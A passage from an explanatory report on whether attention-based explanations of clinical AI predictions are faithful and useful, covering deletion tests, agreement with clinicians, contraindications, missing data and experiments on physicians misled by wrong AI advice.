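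The two binned transformers have the same layers and heads and were trained on the same prediction tasks with data from the same patients. The only difference is that one was first trained to forecast measurements two hours ahead. With that extra training, the comprehensiveness of attention fell from 0.191 to 0.068 when findings were deleted and from 0.053 to 0.019 when they were replaced with the closest reading. A developer therefore cannot rely on published results for the same architecture, or on tests of its own model from before the last round of training.

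Neither Yeo and colleagues nor the PyHealth benchmark compared plain attention with gradient-weighted attention on the same clinical model. A developer with access to the model's internals should make that comparison before choosing which list to show physicians. At the speeds the benchmark reports, comparing them on a thousand patients would take a few minutes.

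## Comparing the highlights with clinicians' own judgement

The deletion tests involve no clinicians, but a physician reading the display will compare the highlights with their own view of what matters in the case. Developers often check how well the two match, which is a measure of plausibility. The comparison can expose a model that relies on the wrong findings, but only if the highlights are faithful.

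### Overlap and ranking scores

The usual method is to have clinicians mark the relevant findings or image regions, ideally before they see the highlights. If H is the set of highlighted findings and C the set the clinician marked, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|H\cap C|}{|H|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|H\cap C|}{|C|},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap C|}{|H\cup C|}$$

Suppose a physician marks tremor and asthma for the propranolol patient, and the display highlights the two findings with the most attention, tremor and heart rate. Precision, recall and the F1 score that combines them are all 0.5. The intersection over union (IoU) is 0.33, because the two lists share one of three distinct findings.

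Ranking scores compare the whole order of the findings. If the physician ranks asthma first, followed by tremor, heart rate and blood pressure, the rank correlation is −0.2 with the attention weights and 0.8 with the size of weight × value.

These scores depend on what the clinician was asked. A physician asked which findings support propranolol would mark the tremor and the raised blood pressure, but one asked which findings should decide whether to prescribe it would also mark the asthma.

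*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) examined a dataset in which two teams of professional medical coders marked evidence in hospital records. Medical coders assign standard diagnosis and procedure codes, largely for billing. One team marked enough text to justify each code, and the other marked everything relevant, which produced roughly three times as much evidence per document. The shorter markings should have been a subset of the longer ones, but they were a strict subset for only 55 of the 331 codes that both teams assigned.

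*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that evaluations should allow for several valid explanations when a task is ambiguous, instead of treating one person's answer as the standard. At a minimum, a developer should have two clinicians mark the same cases independently. The level of agreement between them is a realistic target for the highlights.

### The same design under two measures

The choice of score can greatly change how good similar highlights look. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) had medical professionals mark the evidence for diagnosis and procedure codes in 150 discharge summaries. The study compared these markings with the 200 tokens that received the most attention in PLM-ICD, a transformer that assigns the codes. The F1 score was 0.5% when a highlighted passage had to match a marked one exactly, and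 8.8% when matching words anywhere in the document counted.

Beckh and colleagues used more lenient categories to test a modified version of PLM-ICD. They classed each match as exact, proximate (every marked passage had at least one highlighted token, and any stray tokens were within ten tokens of it), partial or absent. The best model highlighted at least one correct token in about 80% of cases, but exact matches were much rarer. Its highlights had advantages over plain attention because other researchers had already trained the model on marked evidence, and Beckh and colleagues multiplied its attention weights by a gradient-based score. In about half of the cases with no match, the highlighted text still meant the same thing as the marked text, for instance because the model had highlighted the same word elsewhere in the document.

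One correct token may be enough for a coder who only needs to find the right paragraph, but a physician also needs the words that change the token's meaning, such as "no history of".

Li and colleagues also gave language models the codes and asked them to find the supporting text. The best, Google's Gemini 2-Flash, scored 37.3% on the measure where PLM-ICD scored 8.8%. But Gemini looked for evidence for each code without access to PLM-ICD's reasons for assigning it. If a hospital showed Gemini's passages beside PLM-ICD's codes, the display would be more convincing but would not better explain why PLM-ICD assigned those codes.

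### Attention maps for rectal cancer

Physicians may hope that a sensible-looking explanation means they can trust the prediction. *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues, 2023) tested this on data from 900 patients with rectal cancer at one Japanese institution. A transformer combined an MRI scan with 18 clinical items, such as age, tumor markers and lymph node size, to predict whether cancer had spread to the pelvic lymph nodes. Tissue examined after surgery showed whether it had. The highlights came from the 2020 version of Chefer, Gur and Wolf's gradient-based method.

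A radiologist, a colorectal surgeon and a radiation oncologist, each with more than ten years' experience, jointly scored the attention maps without knowing the surgical results. They gave a map the best score if attention was concentrated in the pelvic lymph node area, and the worst if attention was more prominent elsewhere. Of the 100 test patients, 18% had maps with the best score, 44% the middle one and 38% the worst.

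The specialists agreed on one ranking of the clinical items by relevance, and the researchers compared it with each patient's attention ranking. The rank correlation averaged 0.11 and ranged from −0.49 to 0.65. Some of the disagreement may come from using one ranking for all patients, which is a crude standard because a very large lymph node might matter most in one patient and a tumor marker in another.

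The specialists' agreement with the explanations did not help to identify correct predictions. Its correlation with correctness was 0.03 for the MRI maps and −0.03 for the clinical items, neither distinguishable from zero. An uncertainty score that ignores the explanations did better. To calculate it, the researchers ran each prediction 100 times on slightly shifted or mirrored versions of the scan and measured how much the output varied. The score had a correlation of −0.30 with correctness, and adding the specialists' agreement did not strengthen this (−0.28).

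The model was weak, which limits how far this result generalizes. It was right for 60 of the 100 test patients, while always predicting "no spread" to the lymph nodes would have been right for 57. Agreement between the highlights and clinicians' judgement could be more informative with a better model. But there is reason to expect little from it even then, because a map shows where the model's attention fell, not how the model interpreted what was there, and a model can attend to the lymph nodes and still misinterpret them.

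### Radiologists' annotations and the problem of background

A second imaging study, *Is our attention misplaced?* (Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle, 2026), reports much higher agreement. The researchers compared a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, with ResNet50, an older type of image network. They used collections of 18,000 chest X-rays and 10,000 mammograms in which radiologists had marked abnormal regions. They produced the transformer's maps with attention rollout. For ResNet50, they covered parts of each image with a gray square and recorded how the output changed.

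| Images and model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Agreement with radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 70.4% | 78.6% | 88.07% |
| Chest X-rays, transformer | 77.4% | 61.3% | 94.72% |
| Mammograms, ResNet50 | 90.3% | 90.7% | 94.85% |
| Mammograms, transformer | 95.5% | 96.0% | 96.96% |

Agreement here is the share of pixels that the map and the radiologist either both marked or both left unmarked. Most of an image is normally unmarked, so this share is high for almost any map with few highlights. Each image had 50,176 pixels (224 by 224). If a radiologist marks 2,000 of them, a blank map agrees on 96%. A map that highlights 2,000 entirely different pixels agrees on 92%, although its IoU is zero. The study gives no score for a blank map, so its percentages do not show that either model's highlights were in the right place.

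The comparison between the two models is also hard to interpret, because they differed in training and explanation method as well as in design. Zhu and colleagues trained the transformer on medical images from the start, while most of ResNet50 kept its weights from training on everyday photographs. On chest X-rays, the transformer agreed more with radiologists but missed more of the abnormal images (lower sensitivity), so a buyer who chose between the two by agreement score would get the one that detects less disease.

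### Surgical video and unequal agreement

An average can hide differences between groups of users. SAIS is a transformer that rates surgeons' skill from video and uses its attention weights to highlight the important frames. Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) tested these highlights in *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, using clips of surgeons stitching during robot-assisted prostate removal. They trained the system at the University of Southern California (USC) and applied it there and at St. Antonius Hospital in Germany and Houston Methodist Hospital in Texas.

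Two raters used strict criteria to mark the frames that justified a low skill rating. For needle handling, for example, low skill meant grasping the needle three or more times. They practiced until their markings overlapped by 80%, and the researchers kept only the frames that both had marked.

The score was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), computed by lowering the threshold for highlighting step by step and recording precision and recall each time. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of frames that the raters marked, which was about 0.30. For needle handling at USC, attention scored 0.488, which is better than chance but far from the raters' judgment.

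The researchers then split the results by prostate size, because a large prostate can make the operation longer. At USC, the explanations were less reliable for surgeons operating on larger prostates.

| Needle handling (AUPRC) | USC | St. Antonius | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, prostates up to 49 ml | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Attention, larger prostates | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Attention, all clips | 0.488 | 0.629 | 0.551 |
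| Attention after training with TWIX | 0.595 | 0.687 | 0.617 |
| TWIX's own frame scores | 0.677 | 0.724 | 0.697 |

The gap disappeared at St. Antonius and reversed in Houston, so a hospital can't assume that a vendor's results for different groups will hold for its own staff. AUPRC also rises with the share of frames marked, so a group could score higher with equally good highlights if raters marked more frames in its clips. A developer should check for this before concluding that the system treats the groups differently.

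### Training a model to match human markings

Kiyasseh and colleagues' remedy is TWIX ("training with explanations"), which adds a small component to SAIS that predicts whether a human would mark each frame. The system learns this task together with skill assessment. For needle handling, agreement rose at all three hospitals, even though the training markings came only from USC. In the prostate-size comparison, the score for the worse-served group rose by 0.10 to 0.16.

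Skill assessment often improved too. For needle driving, in which the surgeon pushes the needle through tissue, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.822 to 0.850 at USC, with similar gains elsewhere. But the explanations for needle driving hardly came closer to the raters' markings. Human markings can therefore make a model more accurate without making its highlights more plausible.

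Better agreement does not prove faithfulness either. TWIX's frame scores predict what a rater would mark, and the skill rating does not depend on them, so the scores could match the raters perfectly while the rating relied on something else in the video. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise argue that training systems to write explanations from human examples rewards plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness.

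Training the attention weights themselves ties the explanation more closely to the prediction, but the results on text are mixed. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), training attention on words that people had marked made it faithful on one collection of texts but not on another, possibly because the markings in the second were long and contained redundant words. The paper also warns that a model may bypass attention through a hidden pathway. *REFER* (2023) varied the amount of human marking in the training data and found no clear relationship with faithfulness.

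A developer could train the propranolol system's display in this way. Physicians would mark asthma whenever propranolol was an option, so the display would learn to put it near the top. This could prevent a bad prescription, but a physician might also conclude that the model had taken the asthma into account and treated it as harmless. An accurate label for the list would be "findings physicians usually consider". Before calling the list the model's reasons, the developer would have to repeat the deletion tests after training and show that the highlighted findings affect the output.

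### CLIX-M as a procedure for clinician review

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, offer a more structured way to collect clinicians' opinions than asking whether a display looks right. ("XAI" means explainable AI.) The checklist has 14 items, and a development team could apply it as follows:

1. State what the explanation is for, such as helping a physician to judge a recommendation or helping a developer to find faults.
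2. Have several clinicians rate explanations for individual patients on three four-point scales: relevance to the task, coherence with clinical reasoning, and actionability (whether the physician can do something with the information).
3. Report the three scales separately, as the number of ratings in each category. A combined score has little meaning, because an explanation can be coherent and still useless.
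4. Have data scientists compare the explanations with a known correct answer if one exists, and measure how much they vary when the data, the model or the explanation method changes.
5. Look for signs of bias, compare the explanations of correct and incorrect predictions, and report the limitations.

The acceptable rating depends on the use. For the propranolol patient, asthma would score high on all three scales. Brankovic and colleagues give length of stay as an example of a finding that predicts deterioration but that clinicians cannot act on. They recommend that dashboards show only highly relevant, actionable variables, with others as optional context.

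That advice could make a display less faithful. If a model relies heavily on length of stay and the dashboard leaves it out, the physician sees only the sensible part of what the model used. None of the 14 items explicitly requires a deletion test. With real patients, the "correct answer" in the fourth step is often a clinical cause, so the comparison again measures agreement with clinical judgement. A team that uses CLIX-M should add a faithfulness test. The checklist is provisional, and its developers plan to seek expert consensus through a Delphi process of several rounds.

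In *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification* (Zhao, Hu and Fang, 2026), twelve rehabilitation specialists rated 100 attention displays from a model for patients with rare diseases. On a five-point scale, the averages were 4.01 for consistency with clinical knowledge, 3.82 for relevance and 3.54 for actionability. The specialists also rated the potential to mislead, at 2.31. Asking clinicians about this is useful for assessing wording and layout, but their answers can't reveal whether a display is unfaithful to the model.

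### Reading agreement and faithfulness together

| | Highlights pass the deletion tests | Highlights fail the deletion tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians agree with them | The model used findings that clinicians consider relevant, but may have weighed them wrongly | The display is convincing but misdescribes the model |
| Clinicians disagree with them | The model used something unexpected: a shortcut, a real signal, or a finding the clinicians forgot to mark | The explanation method is at fault, and the model may or may not be |

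An explanation can score well on both measures even when the recommendation is wrong. For example, a list of the three findings that favor propranolol could score well even though the patient has asthma.

Highlights are most dangerous when they agree closely with clinicians' judgement but do not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, cites the argument that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests only the model's accuracy. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue, because users want to understand a decision, not be persuaded that it is correct. A developer who finds high agreement and low faithfulness should remove the highlights or stop presenting them as reasons.

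When clinicians disagree with the highlights, the developer should run the deletion tests first. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that an unreasonable-looking explanation may indicate a fault in the model or in the explanation method. If the highlights fail the tests, the developer needs a better explanation method before asking clinicians about the model.

If they pass, low agreement reflects how the model works and is not a reason to reject the explanation. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that models can use signals unlike human knowledge, so an accurate explanation can receive an unfairly low agreement score. *ExSum* (2022) adds that a correct explanation of such a model should score low, but if two explanations are equally correct, the more familiar one may be preferable because people understand it more easily.

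Three checks can help identify the cause. The developer can show the clinicians the unexpected finding and ask whether they would now mark it. If the display highlighted an asthma inhaler and the physician had marked only the diagnosis, the disagreement is trivial. If nobody can connect the finding with the disease, the developer can check whether it reflects hospital routine, as visits from a priest did in the intensive care model. Finally, the developer can test the model at a hospital with different routines, where a shortcut is likely to lose its predictive value but a real signal should keep most of it. Kiyasseh and colleagues acknowledge that requiring explanations to match human ones could prevent the discovery of such signals.

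These checks should come before any training on human markings. Such training can make the highlights match the clinicians' view regardless of what caused the disagreement. If the cause was a shortcut, the model may keep using it even though the highlights no longer show it.

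## Contraindications, missing data and evidence against a recommendation

Attention weights cannot be negative, and an unrecorded finding has no token to receive a weight. Any display of attention weights has these limits because of how attention works, even if it passes every deletion test and clinicians agree with it.

### Weights have no sign

In the one-layer propranolol model, asthma has a value of −6 and counts against the drug. If a fault in the training data had produced a value of +6 instead, the model would treat asthma as a reason to prescribe and give propranolol a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.74. The attention weights would be the same, because they depend only on the queries and keys, so the physician would still see asthma at 8%.

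A physician who notices asthma on the list might assume that the model weighed it and found the benefits greater. That is roughly true of the original model and false of the faulty one, but the assumption is dangerous in both cases because it gives the physician a reason to sign an order that the drug's label rules out.

### The faithfulness violation test

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, devised a check on whether an attribution's sign matches the finding's effect. The test takes the item x* with the largest score, ignoring the sign, removes it from the input x, and measures the fall in the probability of the model's original answer ŷ:

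$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat{y}}-f(x\setminus x^{*})_{\hat{y}}$$

A violation occurs when the score and ΔC have opposite signs. Attention weights are always positive, so a violation means that the model's confidence rose when the top item was removed, and that the display had highlighted evidence against the answer.

Liu and colleagues tested nine attribution methods, but not on medical data. They used transformers that answered questions about images and simpler models, mostly text classifiers, which were older networks with an added attention layer.

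| Method | Violations, transformers | Violations, simpler models |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 46.8% | 42.5% |
| Raw attention | 45.4% | 30.9% |
| Attention rollout | 43.4% | Not applicable |
| Norm-based | 42.3% | 24.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 41.9% | 9.5% |
| Attention × gradient, last layer only | 28.7% | 6.9% |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | 21.2% | Not applicable |

In the transformers, raw attention had the wrong sign almost as often as random scores did. Liu and colleagues found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were similar whether or not an explanation failed the test. Both measures remove or keep many items at once, which can hide a single top-ranked item with the wrong sign.

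The sign of the gradient accounts for much of the improvement. On one set of image questions, raw attention had a violation rate of 40%. Multiplying the attention by the full gradient reduced the rate to 6%, but multiplying by the gradient's absolute value reduced it only to 25%.

Raw attention passes the test on the propranolol patient because the top finding is tremor, and removing it lowers the probability. The test doesn't cover asthma, which is at the bottom of the list. If a developer extended the test to every finding, raw attention would fail on asthma, because removing it raises the probability. It would also fail on heart rate, even though removing that raises the probability only negligibly, so an extended test needs a minimum effect size.

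Gradient-weighted attention drops negative contributions such as the asthma's. A low violation rate for this method suggests that the top finding supported the recommendation, but the patient may still have a contraindication that the display omits.

### Negated findings

Clinicians often record that a finding is absent. *Implicit Negative Feedback in Clinical Information Retrieval* (2016) cites an estimate that 39% to 83% of clinical observations are negated. Software can lose the negation before a model makes a prediction. In *NSIDDx* (2026), a design for diagnostic support in low-resource settings, the step that matches symptoms to standard terms turned denied symptoms into positive evidence in 26 cases. For example, it recorded one patient's denial of hemoptysis (coughing up blood) as hemoptysis.

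A model can also misread the text itself. *Deep EHR* (2018) describes a note that mostly lists symptoms the patient did not have, including those of stroke. The patient had no stroke, but the predicted probability of one was 0.86 from the plain text and 0.33 when the software tagged each negated term. Newer models still make such mistakes. In a *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) test on 235 chest X-rays, Google's MedGemma reversed presence and absence 215 times when the negated answer began "No evidence of".

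A highlight on "asthma" in the phrase "no history of asthma" doesn't show whether the model accounted for the "no". A model that ignores the "no" may give "asthma" a large weight, but so may a model that processes the phrase correctly, because an earlier layer has already added information about the "no" to the representation of "asthma".

*The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) measured a gradient-based attribution score of 0.107 for the negation in a prompt about fluid around the lungs. Training on image and text pairs with opposite meanings raised the score to 0.127. Neither score shows how often the model interprets negation correctly, though the paper takes the increase as a sign of better understanding.

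Running the model on both the original note and an edited copy is more informative. If a note contains "no history of asthma", the developer can delete the "no" and check whether the probability of propranolol falls. If it hardly changes, the model is not using the negation, or not using asthma at all.

### Findings that nobody recorded

Suppose the propranolol patient has asthma but no one recorded it. The model receives three findings and gives propranolol a probability of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the full record. The display shows tremor at 63%, heart rate at 23% and blood pressure at 14%, all of which support the recommendation. The display may be perfectly faithful to the model, since those three findings were its only input.

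*Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on a nine-billion-parameter model that chose among 24 diseases from short descriptions of symptoms. The model gave one invented patient a probability of more than 99.99% for psoriasis. Without the clause about dry, silvery scales, that probability fell to 0.12%, and the model chose impetigo, a skin infection, at 99.59%. A patient who forgot to mention the scales would therefore have received a different diagnosis with almost the same confidence.

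Some software replaces a missing value with a substitute, such as the average for other patients. The model can assign attention weight to the substitute's token, so the display may highlight a result that no laboratory produced.

### Explanations when whole types of data are missing

Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured how much credit explanations give to data the model never received. The study used the complete records of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment. A small transformer with one token for each of six types of data predicted whether they would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. Kamalov hid every combination of the four costly types (MRI, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and genotype) and explained each prediction with Shapley values. The measure was the share of the total attribution,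 ignoring signs, that went to the hidden types M:

$$\text{phantom attribution}=\frac{\sum_{k\in M}|\phi_k|}{\sum_{k}|\phi_k|}$$

| What replaced the hidden data | Phantom attribution |
|---|---|
| Values estimated from the person's other data | 22.6% |
| The average in the training data | 17.8% |
| A learned placeholder | 13.5% |
| Nothing (the token was removed) | 13.1% |
| The average, with a flag marking it as missing | 11.7% |

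With all four types hidden, the share rose to between 28% and 45%. The choice of strategy made little difference to prediction accuracy.

Removing the token altogether does not guarantee a share of zero, because a missing token also changes the output. When the asthma token is removed from the propranolol model, its weight shifts to the other findings and the log-odds rise. A method that compares the patient with people who have an entry there will attribute that rise to the missing entry. Kamalov acknowledges that the measure cannot separate this effect from credit for invented values.

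The choice of baseline can also hide phantom attribution. When Kamalov filled in missing values with averages and used the average patient as the baseline, phantom attribution was exactly zero because the filled-in values matched the baseline. A vendor could report that zero without having improved anything.

Kamalov then had four language models turn the attributions into 51,200 short reports for physicians. The three smaller models acknowledged the missing data in 48% of cases when the prompt did not point it out, and in 88% when it did. They were right only 27% to 41% of the time about whether obtaining the missing test would change the prediction, which matters more to a physician, and they usually overstated the test's value. The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, tended to understate it.

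The attributions did not contain the answer, so the language models' statements were guesses. Accuracy rose to 69% for the smaller models and 99.9% for Sonnet when a program checked their statements by restoring the hidden data and rerunning the prediction. The reports covered only 40 of the participants, but the reason for the improvement should hold elsewhere. With a real patient, the developer would have to rerun the model on plausible values for the missing result, because the true value is unknown.

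### Effects that depend on two findings

When a display shows one score per finding, a physician may add the scores up. In the propranolol model, deleting the tremor lowers the log-odds by 1.33 and deleting the asthma raises them by 0.60. Adding these changes gives predicted log-odds of 0.29 with both findings deleted, but the model outputs 1.00.

The error can matter clinically when two findings are dangerous only in combination. The propranolol label from PD-Rx Pharmaceuticals mentions reports of cardiovascular collapse in patients who took a beta-blocker together with verapamil, another heart drug. A model that predicts collapse might raise the log-odds by 2 only if both drugs are in the record. SHAP would then give each drug +1, the average of the 2 it adds when it comes after the other drug and the 0 it adds when it comes before. The physician would see two moderate risks and could not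 tell that stopping either drug would remove the whole increase. Attention also splits its weight between the two drugs, in a proportion the model has learned.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that, except in trivial cases, transformers cannot behave like additive models, which sum a separate score for each entry. The proof uses a record with one diagnosis repeated several times. Because attention weights sum to 1, attention averages the identical vectors and gives the same output for ten entries as for one, whereas an additive model would count the diagnosis ten times. The proof leaves out the positional information that real transformers add to each token, but in experiments, standard models with this information also failed to learn an additive rule.

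Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token a value, which is its effect on its own, and an importance, which determines its weight beside other tokens. The one-layer propranolol model already has this form. Asthma has a value of −6 and an importance of 0, while tremor has a value of +2 and an importance of 2. A physician could see from these numbers that asthma counts heavily against the drug but that tremor outweighs it because of its higher importance.

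In theory, 2n − 1 runs of the model are enough to find both scores for n different tokens. For 20 tokens, that is 39 runs, compared with more than a million subsets for exact Shapley values. This minimum is numerically unstable, and practical versions use more runs. In tests that removed up to ten words from a text, the two scores predicted the model's output with up to 70% less error than the next best method. But they cannot describe the verapamil example, because a weighted average of two values cannot exceed the larger one. To measure the drugs' combined effect, the developer has to remove them separately and together.

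### Four additions to the display

Developers can add four things to an attention display to address these limits. For the propranolol patient they would show the following.

| Addition | Asthma in the record | Asthma never recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Signed attributions | Asthma appears as evidence against the drug (−0.47) | Nothing |
| Rerun with one finding changed | Without asthma, the probability rises from 0.74 to 0.84 | With asthma added, it falls from 0.84 to 0.74 |
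| Rule-based check against the label | A contraindication alert | Nothing |
| List of missing inputs | No entry for asthma | "Asthma: not recorded" |

### Signed attributions

The developer replaces the attention weights with signed attribution scores, ranks the findings by the size of their contribution, and lists those for and against the recommendation separately. This would expose the faulty model described earlier, because asthma would appear among the reasons to prescribe propranolol.

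Integrated Gradients requires access to the model's internals, and SHAP requires many runs of the model. Because the sign of a finding's attribution can change with the baseline, the display should also state which baseline was used, and this gives the physician more to understand.

### Rerunning the model

A rerun applies the deletion test to the current patient. The software either removes one finding, along with anything else that reveals it, or changes it to its opposite. It then runs the model again and shows the physician the new probability and whether the recommendation changed. It restores each finding before testing the next, and then tests pairs of findings that might interact.

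Testing 40 findings one at a time takes 41 runs of the model, including one with the record unchanged. Testing every pair would take another 780, so someone has to choose which pairs to test. The tests do not require access to the model's internals, so a hospital can run them on a vendor's model.

Ahmed used the same procedure to find the clause about silvery scales. Removing any other clause changed the probability of psoriasis by less than 0.001 percentage points. This result is much more specific than a ranking, but it comes from four illustrative descriptions, not a systematic test. A simpler model might also have made the procedure unnecessary. A linear classifier gives each word or pair of words a fixed weight that anyone can inspect, and on the 240 test cases it was right 98.75% of the time, compared with 95.42% for the large model.

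Reruns can also mislead when the model is wrong. If the developer adds asthma to the record that lacks it, the probability falls only to 0.74 and the system still recommends propranolol. A display might then show the physician that asking about asthma would not change the recommendation, which would be accurate about the model but very bad advice. Kamalov notes the same limit in the dementia study, which counted a statement as correct if it matched the model's behavior, whether or not that behavior was clinically sound.

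### A rule-based check against the drug label

The label's contraindications section is a single sentence of prose. It lists cardiogenic shock (failure of the heart to pump enough blood), an abnormally slow heart rhythm or more than first-degree heart block, bronchial asthma, and known hypersensitivity to the drug. To turn this into a check, the developer has to:

1. Have a pharmacist or physician translate each contraindication into the codes and terms that hospitals use for it.
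2. Search the whole record for them whenever the system recommends the drug, including the notes, with a step that recognizes negation.
3. Show an alert that names the finding, its date and the passage in the label.

Most of the cost is clinical labor, because someone must write rules for every drug the system can recommend and revise them when labels change. The FDA advises developers to keep such information current and display its source prominently, for example through a direct link to the label. Some label wording also requires judgement. The propranolol label contraindicates the drug in asthma, but for chronic bronchitis and emphysema it says that patients should generally not receive beta-blockers and then advises caution, so those conditions may need a weaker alert than asthma.

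The check should not depend on the model's attention. Running it only on the highlighted findings would be faster and produce fewer alerts, but a threshold of 0.10 would miss the asthma, which has a weight of 0.08. Even a threshold of 0.06 would miss it if the record gained one more finding as prominent as the tremor, because the asthma's weight would drop to 0.05. Retraining the model could also switch alerts on or off without any change in the patient or the drug.

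The opposite design is no better. It suppresses the alert when asthma has a large weight, on the assumption that the model has already accounted for it. But the weight can also be large when asthma makes the model more likely to recommend the drug.

A second check is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose the model misses 10% of contraindications and a separate rule-based check misses 5%. If the failures are independent, only 0.5% get past both. If the check examines only what the model attended to, it will miss nearly everything the model missed, and close to 10% will still get past both. The two can never be fully independent, because they use the same record and will both fail if a contraindication such as asthma is not in it.

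### A list of missing inputs

If nobody recorded a patient's asthma, only a list of missing inputs helps. The FDA recommends showing missing data, and the drug's label is a practical guide to which gaps matter. For each contraindication on the label, the software checks whether the patient's record confirms it, rules it out or has no information about it, then lists the ones with no information.

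For the patient with three recorded findings, the list would show that the record has no entry for asthma, a previous reaction to propranolol, or heart block. The physician can ask about the first two and look for an ECG to confirm or rule out the third. The software must distinguish a recorded "no asthma" from an empty field, because a system that reads every empty field as "no" would never produce the list.

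Reading a list of missing data takes physicians time. Records often omit what a patient does not have, so a list of every missing input would be too long to read. Limiting it to findings that would rule out the recommended drug keeps it short. Ordinary software, rather than a language model, should compile the list. In Kamalov's study, the smaller language models sometimes listed data as missing when it was present, but they never did so when they filled in a template with a field for missing data that they could mark "none".

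## Whether highlights help physicians catch wrong recommendations

In experiments where researchers gave physicians wrong advice and recorded their decisions, highlights have not reliably helped physicians reject it. Deletion tests can show that highlights describe a model accurately, and clinicians can judge whether the highlights look sensible, but neither method shows what physicians do when a recommendation is wrong. Asking physicians which display they like doesn't show this either. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) points out that users may prefer a type of explanation that makes them more likely to misinterpret the AI.

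### Wrong advice about mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. The radiologists were shown a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The suggestion was correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

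| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice. The differences in the table probably overstate the harm from wrong advice, because they compare mammograms read with wrong advice to mammograms read with correct advice, rather than to mammograms read without advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

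Screenshots in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show that the interface in this experiment displayed its result as a heatmap, which could be turned off. The experiment is therefore not quite a case of advice without an explanation, though people often cite it as one. It did not compare readers with and without the heatmap, so it cannot show whether the heatmap helped or hindered them. It does show that radiologists can follow wrong advice even when a heatmap is available.

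Physicians are also misled when an AI system misses something. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them. Highlights that leave out the propranolol patient's asthma might have a similar effect, although the study tested missing prompts, not gaps in an explanation.

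In another experiment in the same review, physicians received identical wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Heatmaps that exposed a biased model

The largest trial of highlights used a model whose mistake was visible on the screen. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) randomized 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with heatmaps (226 clinicians) or without them (231). According to The Hospitalist, each clinician was to assess nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI, three with predictions from a sound model, three with predictions from a biased one, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

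The researchers built the biased models to rely on shortcuts. One model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes a heatmap from this model that highlights bone outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age.

| | Change from unassisted accuracy (73.0%) |
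|---|---|
| Sound model, no heatmap | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the points of accuracy lost to the biased models, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate with the biased AI than with no AI. Most of the loss without heatmaps was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

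This trial is stronger evidence against heatmaps than one with subtle errors would have been. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought the heatmaps were obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. The main limits are that the trial was an online survey and that its participants were younger than average. They were also all clinicians who treat patients, and other specialists might have understood the heatmaps better.

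### Explanations that gave no sign of the error

Highlights can expose a wrong recommendation only if they look different when the recommendation is wrong, and in one study of brain tumors they apparently did not. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons and trainees, 29 of whom finished. Participants looked at MRI scans from 25 patients and decided whether each tumor was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. They answered first without help, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing a heatmap.

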